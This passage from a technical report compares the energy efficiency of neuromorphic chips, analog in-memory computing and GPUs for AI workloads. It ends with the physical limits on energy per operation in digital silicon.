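Graphcore built the IPU as an AI chip, without special circuits for spikes. Each of its many cores has its own memory, as in NorthPole, and can read it quickly in any order. This suits the simulation, which takes little arithmetic but many scattered memory reads. Schöfmann and colleagues also grouped the cores so that each one handles spikes from only a sixteenth of the neurons. The IPU result still suggests that much of the advantage of neuromorphic hardware on this task comes from local memory, which a chip can have without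 being neuromorphic.

GPUs face the same launch overhead here as on small sensing tasks. Senk and colleagues note that the GPU software launches four programs per time step, each taking at least 2.5 microseconds, for a total of at least 10 microseconds. Each step simulates 100 microseconds, so the launches alone limit the simulation to about ten times real time, however fast the GPU is.

Analog hardware is competitive on a scaled-down version of the model, where the BrainScaleS system used 12 nJ per event. According to Schöfmann and colleagues, the full model would need over 2,000 of the newer BrainScaleS-2 chips because each chip holds only 131,072 synapses.

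### A language model on Loihi 2

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, by Steven Abreu and colleagues at Intel Labs and two universities, describes the best-documented language model on a neuromorphic chip. They started with an existing 370-million-weight model that avoids matrix multiplication. Its weights are ternary, and about 35% of them are zero. Instead of attention, each layer has a recurrent unit that keeps a fixed-size summary, so the model has no growing key-value cache. Such a cache would be a serious problem on Loihi 2, whose cores have very little memory.

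The model uses Loihi 2's graded spikes instead of on-or-off ones, so it is really a sparse, low-precision network.

Abreu and colleagues ran each of the model's 24 blocks on its own Loihi 2 chip and measured the power. For comparison, they ran two ordinary transformers of similar size on the Jetson Orin Nano and two models on an H100. Every test handled one request at a time. The ranges below cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens.

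| System and model | Output tokens per second | Energy per output token (mJ) | Energy per prompt token (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Loihi 2 chips, MatMul-free, 370 million weights | 41.5 | 405 | 3.7 |
| Jetson, Llama-style, 400 million | 12.8 to 15.2 | 719 to 1,200 | 6.8 to 11.7 |
| Jetson, Qwen, 500 million | 12.6 to 15.4 | 785 to 1,200 | 4.4 to 17.9 |
| H100, transformer, 370 million | 20.9 to 22.9 | 5,500 to 8,200 | 3.8 to 11.3 |
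| H100, MatMul-free, 370 million | 13.2 to 13.5 | 9,800 to 10,100 | 0.9 to 6.1 |

Abreu and colleagues summarise the result as up to three times the throughput and half the energy of a transformer on an edge GPU. The Jetson, at its best text length, used 1.8 to 1.9 times as much energy per output token as Loihi 2. Loihi 2's advantage reached about three times at 16,000 tokens, because the transformers slow down as the text grows and the recurrent model on Loihi 2 doesn't. For reading prompts, the Qwen model at its best length used only 1.2 times as much energy as Loihi 2.

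The Jetson used twice as much energy as Loihi 2, but it ran a much better model, Qwen. The 370-million-weight model converted for Loihi 2 averaged 39.8% on six benchmarks when simulated on a GPU, matching its score before conversion. A transformer of the same size scored 41.1%, and Qwen scored 51.1% with only 35% more weights. Abreu and colleagues attribute much of Qwen's lead to better training, so the Loihi 2 model's architecture may be able to catch up.

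The Loihi 2 measurement also leaves out the layers that turn tokens into vectors and back, which were not on the chips. In a preliminary test, the final layer took up seven more chips. If energy rose in proportion to the number of chips, each token would take about 520 mJ, and the advantage over the best Jetson result would shrink to a factor of about 1.4. The Jetson ran in 16-bit numbers, although shorter formats would have reduced the data it had to read.

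Extrapolating from one chip underestimated the energy use of the full system. Abreu and colleagues first ran one block on a single chip and calculated that the full model would need 59 mJ per output token, but they measured 405 mJ, about seven times as much. Communication between the chips partly explains why the full system was slower. While the model generates output, only one chip works at a time and the other 23 idle. When it processes a prompt, all 24 chips work at once on different tokens, so a prompt token takes about 110 times less energy than an output token.

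Xu and colleagues cite a deployment of a similar model on Loihi 2 that used up to ten times less energy than edge GPUs. This is close to the 12-fold saving the one-chip calculation would imply, but far from the twofold saving Abreu and colleagues measured on the full system.

### What a data-centre GPU would change

In the table, an H100 uses at least 14 times as much energy per output token as Loihi 2. But the H100 was running far below capacity, drawing about 123 of its rated 700 watts while running the transformer. Its memory can deliver all 370 million weights in about 0.2 milliseconds, yet each token took 45 milliseconds. The GPU must have spent over 99% of that time on something other than reading weights, probably software overhead.

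Better software alone closes much of the gap. In the Exstill measurements described earlier, a newer B300 serving one user used less than a fifth of the energy per token that the H100 used here, while running a model over four times the size. With 16 users, it used less energy per token than Loihi 2 did on its much smaller model.

Batching changes the comparison even more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the energy of an H100 running models of 8 and 32 billion weights. Processing 64 requests at a time instead of one cut the energy per output token 43- to 47-fold. If the small transformer benefited as much, its 5,500 mJ would fall to about 120 mJ, less than a third of Loihi 2's figure. This estimate is rough because small models behave differently, but it suggests that a data-centre operator with many users would save energy with the GPU.

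Loihi 2 could also use less energy per output token if it served many users. Processing different users' tokens at the same time could keep all the chips busy, and the energy per output token might then approach the 3.7 mJ that Loihi 2 uses to read each prompt token. Abreu and colleagues tested only single requests, and each extra user would need a separate copy of the neurons' states. Even at 3.7 mJ, Loihi 2 would use 10 pJ for each weight in the model, whereas the heavily batched B200 server from the earlier comparison uses about 2 pJ.

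Capacity is another obstacle. The 370-million-weight model needs 31 chips when its output layer is on the chips too, or one chip for every 12 million weights. At that ratio, a model with 70 billion weights would need nearly 6,000 chips.

### Spiking language models in 2026

Some newer spiking models have measured energy figures, though not from neuromorphic chips. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) ran a spiking model with 194 million weights on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU. It used about 2,850 mJ per token, against 905 mJ for a similarly sized version of GPT-2. The spiking model drew less power but took four times as long, because its neurons update one step after another and a GPU is best at large dense multiplications. These are rough values based on a single power reading after each run. The paper gives no projection for neuromorphic hardware, and notes that only two of the model's main matrix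 operations receive spikes as input.

Its successor, *SymbolicLight V2* (2026), did better on different hardware, an FPGA with integer arithmetic. It used 44 mJ per output token, against 403 mJ for the same model on an RTX 5090, and the FPGA was 1.6 times as fast. With the prompt included, the GPU used 7.4 times as much energy. However, the GPU used 32-bit floating-point numbers and ran in its fastest setting rather than its most energy-efficient one, and the two power sensors were not calibrated against each other. Both devices also served one request at a time, and batching on the H100 reduced energy use by much more than a factor of nine.

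Other 2026 results are calculations, including Xu and colleagues' estimate of a thirteenfold saving. In *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models*, Wu, Ruah and colleagues (2026) study a translation model with about 250 million weights. It fills in several tokens at once, so each reading of the weights serves all of them. The model also uses a more efficient spike code, in which a spike counts twice as much at each step as at the step before. An extra bit of precision then takes one more step, instead of twice as many steps.

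Wu and colleagues ran this model on a conventional GPU system to count how often its neurons stayed silent. They then multiplied the number of operations by 0.05 pJ and the number of weight bits by either 10 pJ (for external memory) or 0.5 pJ (for on-chip memory). Their formula omits the energy for delivering spikes and updating neurons' states, which is much of the total in more complete energy models.

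It does show a conflict between the two ways of saving memory reads. The chip can skip an input's weights only if that input stays silent at every step and for every token in the block. The probability of having to read them is

1 − σ^(B × T),

where σ is the share of possible spikes that don't occur, B is the number of tokens in the block and T is the number of steps. Suppose that 90% of possible spikes don't occur and there are eight steps. For a single token, the chip still has to read 57% of the weights. For a block of four tokens it has to read 97%, so sparsity hardly reduces the memory traffic any more, although it still saves arithmetic.

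### Hala Point and other large systems

Intel's largest neuromorphic machine, Hala Point, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven. It can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel delivered it to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024 and reported that it performs over 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule on conventional neural networks, more than three times the B200's peak of 4.5 trillion.

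Intel describes the test conditions in a footnote to its announcement. The test network had 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons each, and its input was random noise. Intel had removed 90% of the weights, and only 10% of the neurons were active at a time, so only about one MAC in a hundred was necessary. Intel also states that Hala Point can process 380 trillion synapses per second, so its headline speed of 20 quadrillion operations per second must include operations that the chips skipped.

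If Intel counts a MAC as two operations, 15 trillion operations per joule means 0.13 pJ per MAC, including the skipped ones. Since the chips performed only about 1% of the MACs, each one they performed would have taken about 13 pJ, while the B200 at its peak uses about 0.44 pJ. So Hala Point would use less energy than the B200 only on networks that need fewer than about 3% of their MACs. This estimate is crude because it attributes all the energy to the MACs performed and assumes a fully busy GPU. Networks that sparse may exist for video or radio signals, but a test on random noise can't show whether they would still be accurate.

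Sandia planned to use Hala Point for research in device physics, computer architecture and other scientific problems. Researchers have also used Loihi 2 for brain models of realistic complexity. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes an earlier project that put the whole wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, on 12 chips. Twelve chips can nominally hold 12 million neurons and 1.4 billion synapses, but the irregular wiring of a real brain probably fills them long before they reach those limits.

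SpiNNaker2 machines use boards of 48 chips, each with 152 small processor cores. *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026) takes its estimate of SpiNNaker2's power, 390 milliwatts, from a language-modelling benchmark. Without the speed and accuracy SpiNNaker2 reached on that benchmark, this figure doesn't show how its energy per token compares with a GPU's.

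### What the favourable results have in common

| Task | Neuromorphic or spiking system | Rival | Rival's energy (system = 1) | What would shrink the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting odd machine noises | 16 Loihi 2 chips | V100S GPU | 6.6 to 132 | Few samples per second; a low-power rival |
| Writing text, 370 million weights | 24 Loihi 2 chips | Jetson Orin Nano | 1.8 to 3 | Output layer on the chips; shorter numbers on the GPU |
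| The same | The same | H100, one user | 14 to 25 | Batching; better GPU software |
| Writing text, spiking model | FPGA | RTX 5090, one user | 9 | Batching; shorter numbers on the GPU |
| Random noise through a pruned network | Hala Point | B200 at its peak | 3 | A less sparse network |
| Simulating cortex | SpiNNaker | V100 | 0.8 | Already behind, on a much older process |

Almost all of neuromorphic hardware's wins come from tests that handle one input at a time. This is realistic for a live sensor or a single user on a small device, but it prevents the GPU from batching inputs, its best way of saving energy. The models are also small enough to fit in on-chip memory and too small to keep a large GPU busy, so the GPU's idle power and launch overhead matter more than its arithmetic. The largest ratio comes from comparing a sparse network on low-power hardware with a data-centre GPU. Against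 Nvidia's Jetson, which is designed for small devices, the lead falls to a factor of two or three.

The wins therefore don't show that GPUs waste energy on training large models and serving them to many people, the work that dominates AI computing. That work normally uses batching, and the models' weights are too large for the neuromorphic chips' memories. Patel and Singh, in their 2026 survey of hardware for language models, likewise conclude that neuromorphic computing is promising but "not yet production-ready at frontier scale".

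### Can anyone buy one?

Intel still treats its neuromorphic chips as research. It described Hala Point as a prototype that would inform future commercial systems, and it offers tools and support through a research community that qualified groups can join for free. Intel's page about the programme, *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*, features Loihi 2 and mentions no successor, though several websites have reported a commercial chip called Loihi 3.

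Intel is still interested in neuromorphic hardware. Peddie (2026), in *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*, reports that chief executive Lip-Bu Tan wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new chip architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one.

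## Can analog circuits that compute inside memory do better?

The digital chips in the previous sections, including most of the neuromorphic ones, read each weight out of memory before using it. Analog in-memory computing removes that step by doing the arithmetic in the memory devices. It uses Mead's observation that a wire can add currents without logic gates, but for ordinary matrix multiplication instead of spikes.

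### One step for a whole matrix

A crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory device at every crossing. Each device stores a weight as its conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is the voltage times the conductance, so the device multiplies the input by the weight. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into a column wire add up, so the wire sums the products.

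Suppose a matrix has the weights 1 and 2 in one column and 3 and 0.5 in the other, and the inputs are 2 and 1. An engineer could represent each unit of weight by 10 microsiemens (µS) of conductance and each unit of input by 0.1 volts. Each unit of output is then represented by 1 microampere (µA) of current.

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row, 0.2 V | 10 µS gives 2 µA | 30 µS gives 6 µA |
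| Second row, 0.1 V | 20 µS gives 2 µA | 5 µS gives 0.5 µA |
| Total current | 4 µA | 6.5 µA |

Ordinary arithmetic gives the same answers: 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and 2 × 3 + 1 × 0.5 = 6.5. The crossbar performs all four MACs at once without moving the weights. A conductance can't be negative, so real chips use separate devices for positive and negative weights and subtract one current from the other.

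In the example, the devices themselves draw 1.85 microwatts, so a 100-nanosecond pulse would use about 0.05 pJ per MAC. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 0.001 to 0.1 pJ for analog schemes at the level of single devices. A digital 8-bit MAC at 7 nm uses about 0.08 pJ, so analog arithmetic does not always use much less energy.

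The larger saving comes from not reading the weight, since reading one byte from a small on-chip memory at 7 nm takes roughly 12 times the energy of the digital MAC. As with spiking hardware, this advantage shrinks when a digital chip can reuse each weight it reads, so analog computing can help most in cases such as a language model serving a single user.

### Reading out the answer

The result of a crossbar is a current, and the rest of the chip usually needs a number. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of each column measures the current and turns it into bits. Since one conversion covers a whole column, its energy is shared by all the MACs in that column:

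energy per MAC = energy per conversion ÷ number of rows.

*Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (2023) uses a standard estimate for the energy of a b-bit conversion, (100 fJ × b + 0.001 fJ × 4^b) × V², where V is the supply voltage and a femtojoule (fJ) is a thousandth of a picojoule. The first term grows linearly with the number of bits, while the second, which comes from thermal noise, quadruples with every extra bit. The table applies the formula at one volt to a crossbar with 256 rows.

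| Bits | Energy per conversion (pJ) | Energy per MAC (fJ) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 12 | 18 | 70 |
| 14 | 270 | 1,050 |

The digital MAC takes 77 fJ. Conversion uses less than a twentieth of that at 8 bits, almost as much at 12 bits, and far more at 14 bits.

An exact answer would need up to 24 bits, because the product of two 8-bit numbers has up to 16 bits and adding 256 of these products requires another 8. By the formula, a 24-bit conversion would take about 0.3 millijoules, so designers keep only the leading bits and accept a rounding error.

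Many designs avoid the error by storing one bit of each weight per device and feeding in one bit of each input at a time. A column then adds up 256 ones and zeros, and a converter with about 8 bits can read the sum almost exactly. But multiplying 8-bit weights by 8-bit inputs now takes 64 conversions per column instead of one. Conversion alone would use 64 × 3.4 = 216 fJ per MAC, nearly three times the energy of the digital MAC.

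Taller columns share each conversion among more MACs, but their sums have a wider range and need more bits. Andrulis, Chen and colleagues modelled this trade-off for an image-recognition network in *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design* (2024). Their smallest design summed at most 128 values with a 6-bit converter, and their largest summed at most 8,192 with a 9-bit one. The largest worked well only on layers big enough to fill it, and the designs in between used the least energy over the whole network. By the formula above, a full column of 8,192 rows uses 0.14 fJ per value, but a layer with 128 inputs uses 9 fJ per value on the same hardware, twice as much as on the small design.

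Even for large layers, adding rows doesn't always save energy. In some circuits the column averages its inputs instead of adding them, so the signal shrinks as the column grows and the converter has to measure it more precisely. *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications* (2020) calculated that in two of three circuit types, conversion energy grows in proportion to the number of rows even with a fixed number of output bits, so the energy per MAC stops falling.

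These estimates are favourable because the formula leaves out the circuits that drive the inputs and combine the partial results. Andrulis and colleagues also found that published converters with the same specifications can differ in energy use by orders of magnitude. In prototypes, the converters and other circuits around the array usually account for most of the energy use and area, according to *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026).

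### Devices that drift, vary and wear out

An analog weight is a physical property of a device, and it never quite matches the intended value. The best-tested devices use phase-change memory (PCM), in which heat pulses change part of a tiny piece of material between a crystalline state that conducts well and a glassy state that doesn't. Resistive memory (RRAM) instead changes the resistance of a thin insulating layer.

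The conductance of a PCM device falls over time as

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t / t₀)^(−ν),

where t₀ is the time of the first measurement and ν is a small exponent. If every device had the same ν, the chip could correct its output with a single scale factor. But ν differs between devices. Suppose that two weights are equal after one second, with exponents of 0.04 and 0.06. About 12 days later, the first device has 58% of its original conductance and the second has 44%, and no common factor can restore both.

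*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) found that matrix products on IBM's HERMES chip were about as accurate as those of a digital chip with 3-bit weights. Using two devices per weight raised the equivalent precision to between 3 and 4 bits. A fair comparison is therefore with a digital chip that uses 4-bit numbers rather than 8-bit ones.

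Writing a weight is slow because the chip has to approach the target value step by step. HERMES sends a 125-nanosecond pulse, reads the device for several hundred nanoseconds more, and repeats this up to 30 times. At those timings, rewriting one 256-by-256 array could take around 10 milliseconds, enough time for the array to do tens of thousands of matrix products. Writes also use a lot of energy, and each one wears the device a little.

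Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, point out that variation between devices also prevents engineers from training a network once and copying its weights onto every chip without losing accuracy. Engineers have to adjust the network to each chip and may have to recalibrate it as the devices drift.

Training on analog hardware is even harder. Working backwards through the layers accurately normally requires digital calculations between every pair of layers, which in turn require converters. Equilibrium propagation needs no separate backward pass. It runs the same circuit twice, once freely and once with its outputs nudged towards the right answer, and updates each weight using the difference in the voltage across it between the two runs. However, none of the chips described below trains large networks this way.

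### The attention problem

Slow writes that wear out the memory matter little for matrices that stay fixed. In a language model, the feedforward layers use fixed weights, and so do the steps that turn each token into a query, a key and a value, the three vectors that attention works with. But attention then multiplies the queries by the keys, and the values by the result. Both sides of these products depend on the text, so a crossbar would have to store new numbers for every conversation.

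IBM usually leaves this part to digital circuits. Its 2021 study *Toward software-equivalent accuracy on transformer-based deep neural networks with analog memory devices* combined analog weights with attention calculated digitally in 6-bit integers. Keeping attention digital limits the energy saving. If a tenth of a model's original energy use goes to digital circuits, and the analog part becomes 25 times more efficient, the whole model becomes only 7.4 times more efficient. The chip also has to convert the analog results to digital form before every attention step.

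### What fabricated chips have achieved

NeuRRAM, a research chip with 3 million RRAM devices in 48 cores, was an early test of accuracy on several tasks. Wan, Kubendran and colleagues (2022), in *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory*, measured its accuracy at 99.0% on handwritten digits, 85.7% on CIFAR-10 images and 84.7% on spoken commands, which matched software with 4-bit weights. Many earlier groups had simulated part of the calculation, which tends to overstate accuracy. NeuRRAM's efficiency figures are for fully used arrays and exclude the energy for moving data between them.

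HERMES did better on the same images, scoring 92.81% compared with 93.67% for the software version of its network. Its headline efficiency of 9.76 trillion operations per joule applies to a fast, low-precision way of reading the arrays. Le Gallo and colleagues ran all their accuracy tests in a more precise mode, which achieves 2.48 trillion. They also measured 5.24 microjoules for one step of a recurrent network that writes image captions, including the digital processing. The step used at most 4.1 million weights, so the efficiency was at most 1.6 trillion operations per joule.

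IBM's second large PCM chip ran a more demanding network, the speech-transcription model from the MLPerf benchmark, which has 45 million weights. Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023), in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, spread the weights over more than 140 million devices on five chips. The chips send results from one array to the next as pulses of varying length instead of bits, which avoids some conversions. This works only if the receiving array can add up the pulses as they arrive.

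The speech system got 9.26% of words wrong at best. The software version got 7.45% wrong, and the limit for counting as equivalent to it was 8.38%. An earlier configuration's error rate rose from 9.48% to 9.89% in the week after programming. Ambrogio and colleagues calculate that a complete system would process 14 times as many recordings per joule as the best MLPerf entry. This comparison is generous to the analog system, because the system missed the accuracy limit and because the energy of its digital circuits is an estimate. The chips had no such circuits, so an ordinary computer did that part of the work.

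| System | Trillion operations per joule | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| IBM speech chip | 20.0 | One analog array |
| The same | 12.4 | The best of the five chips, measured |
| The same | 6.7 to 6.9 | All five chips, with estimated digital circuits |
| HERMES, fast mode | 9.8 | Matrix products only |
| HERMES, precise mode | 2.5 | Matrix products only |
| HERMES, captioning step | At most 1.6 | Matrix products and digital processing |
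| Nvidia B200, 8-bit | 4.5 | Whole GPU at its peak |
| Nvidia B200, 4-bit | About 10 | Whole GPU at its peak, with no zeros to skip |

On these figures, the analog chips are about as efficient as a current GPU at its peak. The comparison favours the GPU because IBM made both analog chips on an older 14 nm process and GPUs seldom reach their peak in practice. However, the B200's power rating includes its external memory, which makes the GPU look less efficient.

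Figures for single arrays look much better. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) calculates that an analog array built from SRAM, the ordinary on-chip memory, performs about 128 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, 25 times as many as a digital multiplier on a similar 28 nm process. It gets the analog figure by dividing a published 1-bit figure by 64. Neither figure includes the rest of a chip, and in the IBM speech system the other components reduced efficiency by a factor of three. Xu and colleagues warn that converters, calibration and the remaining digital work can cancel the saving in a complete system.

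A transformer has also run on analog hardware. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, published in 2025, put a small language model with 7.1 million weights onto 28.3 million PCM devices. Its average accuracy on seven language-understanding tasks was 1.8% below that of the software version. Drift lowered accuracy by about 5% over 30 days, and regular recalibration cut this loss to less than 1%. The abstract doesn't include an energy figure.

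Seven million weights is about a ten-thousandth of a 70-billion-weight model. HERMES holds 4.2 million weights and the speech chip up to 17.8 million, so a 70-billion-weight model would need nearly 4,000 of the speech chips. IBM's digital NorthPole can hold 384 million 4-bit weights. Analog devices are tiny in principle, but the prototypes use several per weight and surround them with large converters.

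### Language models in simulation

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024) tried to solve the density and attention problems together in *Enabling Energy-Efficient Deployment of Large Language Models on Memristor Crossbar*. They estimate that converters take up about 95% of the area of a conventional crossbar design, and that GPT-3 would need 2,777 ISAAC chips, an earlier design. The memory cells alone would fit in 274 square millimetres at 14 nm, which is smaller than many single processors.

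Their design, from Singapore's research agency A*STAR, therefore separates storage from arithmetic. A large, dense memory holds the weights at only two bits per device, so noise rarely changes a value. The chip copies weights as needed into a small crossbar of ordinary resistors, which it can reconfigure without writing to any memory device. This crossbar can also take in queries, keys and values, so it handles attention. The drawback is that weights move again, although only across the chip, and in that respect the design is closer to a near-memory chip than to a pure crossbar.

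In simulation, the design used 20.4 millijoules to run BERT-Large, a language model from 2018. That is less than a third of the energy used by Nvidia's A100 (65.8 millijoules) or Google's TPUv4 (71.7), with all three scaled to 32 nm. The simulated accuracy was almost unchanged for BERT, but for Phi-1.5, a newer model, it dropped from 41.8% to about 40% on a general-knowledge test.

A*STAR's *Greener crossbars for large language models* (2026) highlights larger gains for the same work. It reports a 68-fold improvement in the product of chip area and running time, and an 18-fold energy saving compared with other memristor crossbars, not with GPUs. Nobody has yet reported fabricating the design.

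### Commercial chips

Mythic, a US start-up, has sold analog chips that store weights in flash memory. ITPro's *Mythic launches power-sipping AI chip* reports that Mythic's M1076 performs 25 trillion operations per second at 3 watts, or 8.3 trillion per joule. A card with 16 of these chips performs 400 trillion operations per second at 75 watts, or only 5.3 trillion per joule. Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026) gives an expected 120 trillion per joule for Mythic's next generation. Microchip supplies the memory technology for that chip, and its figure was not measured on a complete network.

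EnCharge AI's circuits add up electric charge on capacitors instead of using noisy resistive devices. Chipmakers can control the size of capacitors precisely, which removes much of the noise. EnCharge AI (2025) advertises more than 200 trillion operations per second for its EN100 chip within the power limits of a laptop. SRAM-based designs like this avoid drift and slow writes, but Wang and colleagues put the density of SRAM at about 4% of that of RRAM, so large models won't fit on the chip and it has to fetch weights from outside.

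Other products are at an earlier stage. TetraMem has manufactured and begun testing a 22 nm RRAM chip for audio, wearable devices and always-on sensors, and Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* (2026) reports that samples were due in the second half of 2026. The Chinese company Anatrix instead uses analog circuits to solve matrix equations. Its AX100 chip reaches a solution in under 100 nanoseconds, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip*. In the company's own tests, the method cut the computation needed to update two AI models' weights by 92% and 56%.

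These companies chose the market for small devices, where low-power digital chips are already good. According to IEEE Spectrum, analog techniques are competitive there but not yet commercially successful.

### Hardware that samples from noise

Some AI methods need random samples from a complicated probability distribution, and a few start-ups use electrical noise to produce them. A digital chip has to calculate the probabilities and generate random numbers, while a noisy circuit can fluctuate so that the share of time it spends in each state matches that state's probability.

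Normal Computing's first prototype was a circuit board with eight coupled oscillators. The company's researchers set the couplings, let noise drive the circuit, and used the fluctuations to sample from bell-shaped distributions and invert 8-by-8 matrices. The board was a proof of principle, far too small to compete with a GPU. In August 2025 the company announced that it had completed the design of a silicon chip, CN101, for similar tasks.

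Extropic has built a test chip whose transistor circuits produce random bits with adjustable probabilities. In 2025 its researchers used simulations and an energy model to estimate that a larger chip of this kind could generate images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. The images were tiny black-and-white pictures of clothing, from a dataset that conventional networks handle easily.

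Even if the estimate holds up, it wouldn't apply to today's language models. They make one random choice per token after billions of MACs, so a perfect sampler would save almost nothing. Extropic's approach would help only if models that spend most of their work on sampling became as capable as transformers.

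## How far are today's chips from the physical limits of silicon?

Heat makes the charges in a circuit fluctuate at random, and a digital chip has to spend enough energy on each switching event to keep that noise from corrupting its results. It also has to spend energy charging the wires between its transistors, and together these requirements set a minimum energy per operation for digital silicon. The best-known estimate of that minimum is a few hundred times lower than what current GPUs use, but reaching it would require voltages and wires to improve far beyond what the chip industry expects.

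### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing a bit must release heat. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is certainly 0. Two possible states of the memory have become one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T that takes a heat of

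E = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Ordinary logic gates such as AND and OR discard information because several inputs lead to the same output (IEEE, *Reversible Computing*). An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so you can't tell from a 0 which of the three produced it.

Cooling a chip lowers Landauer's bound but doesn't save energy overall, because refrigeration takes work. In September 2026, physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem described a superconducting memory bit that they estimate could run at about five times the bound at 4.2 kelvin. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* notes that this figure comes partly from simulations and excludes refrigeration. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from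 4.2 kelvin to room temperature. Including that work raises the bit's energy use to about five times the room-temperature bound, and real refrigerators need much more.

### Why a working switch needs more

A transistor holds its state behind an energy barrier, and the probability that heat pushes it over a barrier of height E is about e^(−E/kT). If the barrier were only as high as Landauer's energy, that probability would be one half, and the stored bit would be useless.

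If a tenth of the H100's 80 billion transistors switch in each of its 1.83 billion clock cycles per second, the chip has about 5 × 10^26 switching events per year. For heat to cause only one error a year, the energy barrier has to be about 61 kT, or 2.5 × 10^-19 joules, nearly 90 times Landauer's bound. A chip could use lower barriers and correct the errors, but the correction takes energy too. *Energy efficiency limits of logic and memory*, by Agarwal, Cook and colleagues, looks for the best compromise, but its new correction methods lower the limit only about twofold.

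Speed raises the energy further. A conventional chip charges a transistor by connecting it to a fixed supply voltage and later drains the charge to ground, which is fast but turns practically all of the stored energy into heat. The voltage also has to be high enough to separate "on" from "off". In an ideal transistor at room temperature, the current changes at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts, so at the theoretical minimum supply of 36 millivolts, a transistor carries only four times as much current when on as when off.

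### A model with two terms

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient a chip could become if it still used CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all digital chips. They added the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Q is the energy per switch, N is the number of switches per operation, C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average wire length, and V is the supply voltage. N appears twice because each switch is assumed to charge one wire. The calculation uses a range for each quantity and is for 4-bit operations.

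| Quantity | Optimistic end | Pessimistic end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (J) | 3 × 10^-20 | 10^-18 | 1.7 × 10^-19 |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance (picofarads per metre) | 20 | 200 | 63 |
| Wire length (nm) | 12.5 | 190 | 49 |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

The middle is the geometric mean, which lies the same factor from both ends.

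To estimate the number of switches, Ho and colleagues started from a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 small adders, which needs 368 transistors. They trimmed this to 300 because designers can usually merge some parts. Typically only a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in a given cycle, which gives a low estimate of 30. The high estimate allows ten times as many transistors for control and other overhead, and assumes they all switch. This overhead seems realistic given the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. Even if only a third of them serve that arithmetic, that is about ten times what a bare 16-bit multiplier should need.

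Based on the H100's power, each switching transistor is estimated to charge about 240 nm of wire, five times the spacing between transistor gates in a 3 nm process. That spacing is projected to shrink only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037 in the industry's roadmap, so the pessimistic end of the range for wire length is five times 38, or 190 nm. The optimistic end assumes transistors 2.5 nm wide.

### The middle case by hand

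With the middle values, the transistors use

1.7 × 10^-19 × 300 = 5.2 × 10^-17 J,

and the wires use

6.3 × 10^-11 × 4.9 × 10^-8 × 300 × 0.06 = 5.5 × 10^-17 J,

where 0.06 is the voltage squared. The total is 1.1 × 10^-16 joules, or about 0.11 femtojoules (fJ), which corresponds to 9 × 10^15 FLOP/J.

Ho and colleagues drew thousands of random combinations from the ranges and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J, half the middle case. The mean is lower because the two energies add, so a high value for either one raises the total a lot, while a low value for one can't bring the total below the other.

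To compare this estimate with the H100, Ho and colleagues converted it to 16-bit numbers. The energy needed for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divided the estimate by 16, which gave 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J. The H100 reaches 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J, 207 times less. Their summary of the work gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times, which covers roughly one standard deviation either side. By their model, there is therefore about a one-in-three chance that the true factor lies outside that range.

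### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the middle case and moves one quantity at a time to either end of its range.

| Quantity changed | FLOP/J at the pessimistic end | FLOP/J at the optimistic end |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per operation | 0.9 × 10^15 | 93 × 10^15 |
| Supply voltage | 2.6 × 10^15 | 16 × 10^15 |
| Energy per switch | 2.8 × 10^15 | 16 × 10^15 |
| Wire length | 3.7 × 10^15 | 15 × 10^15 |
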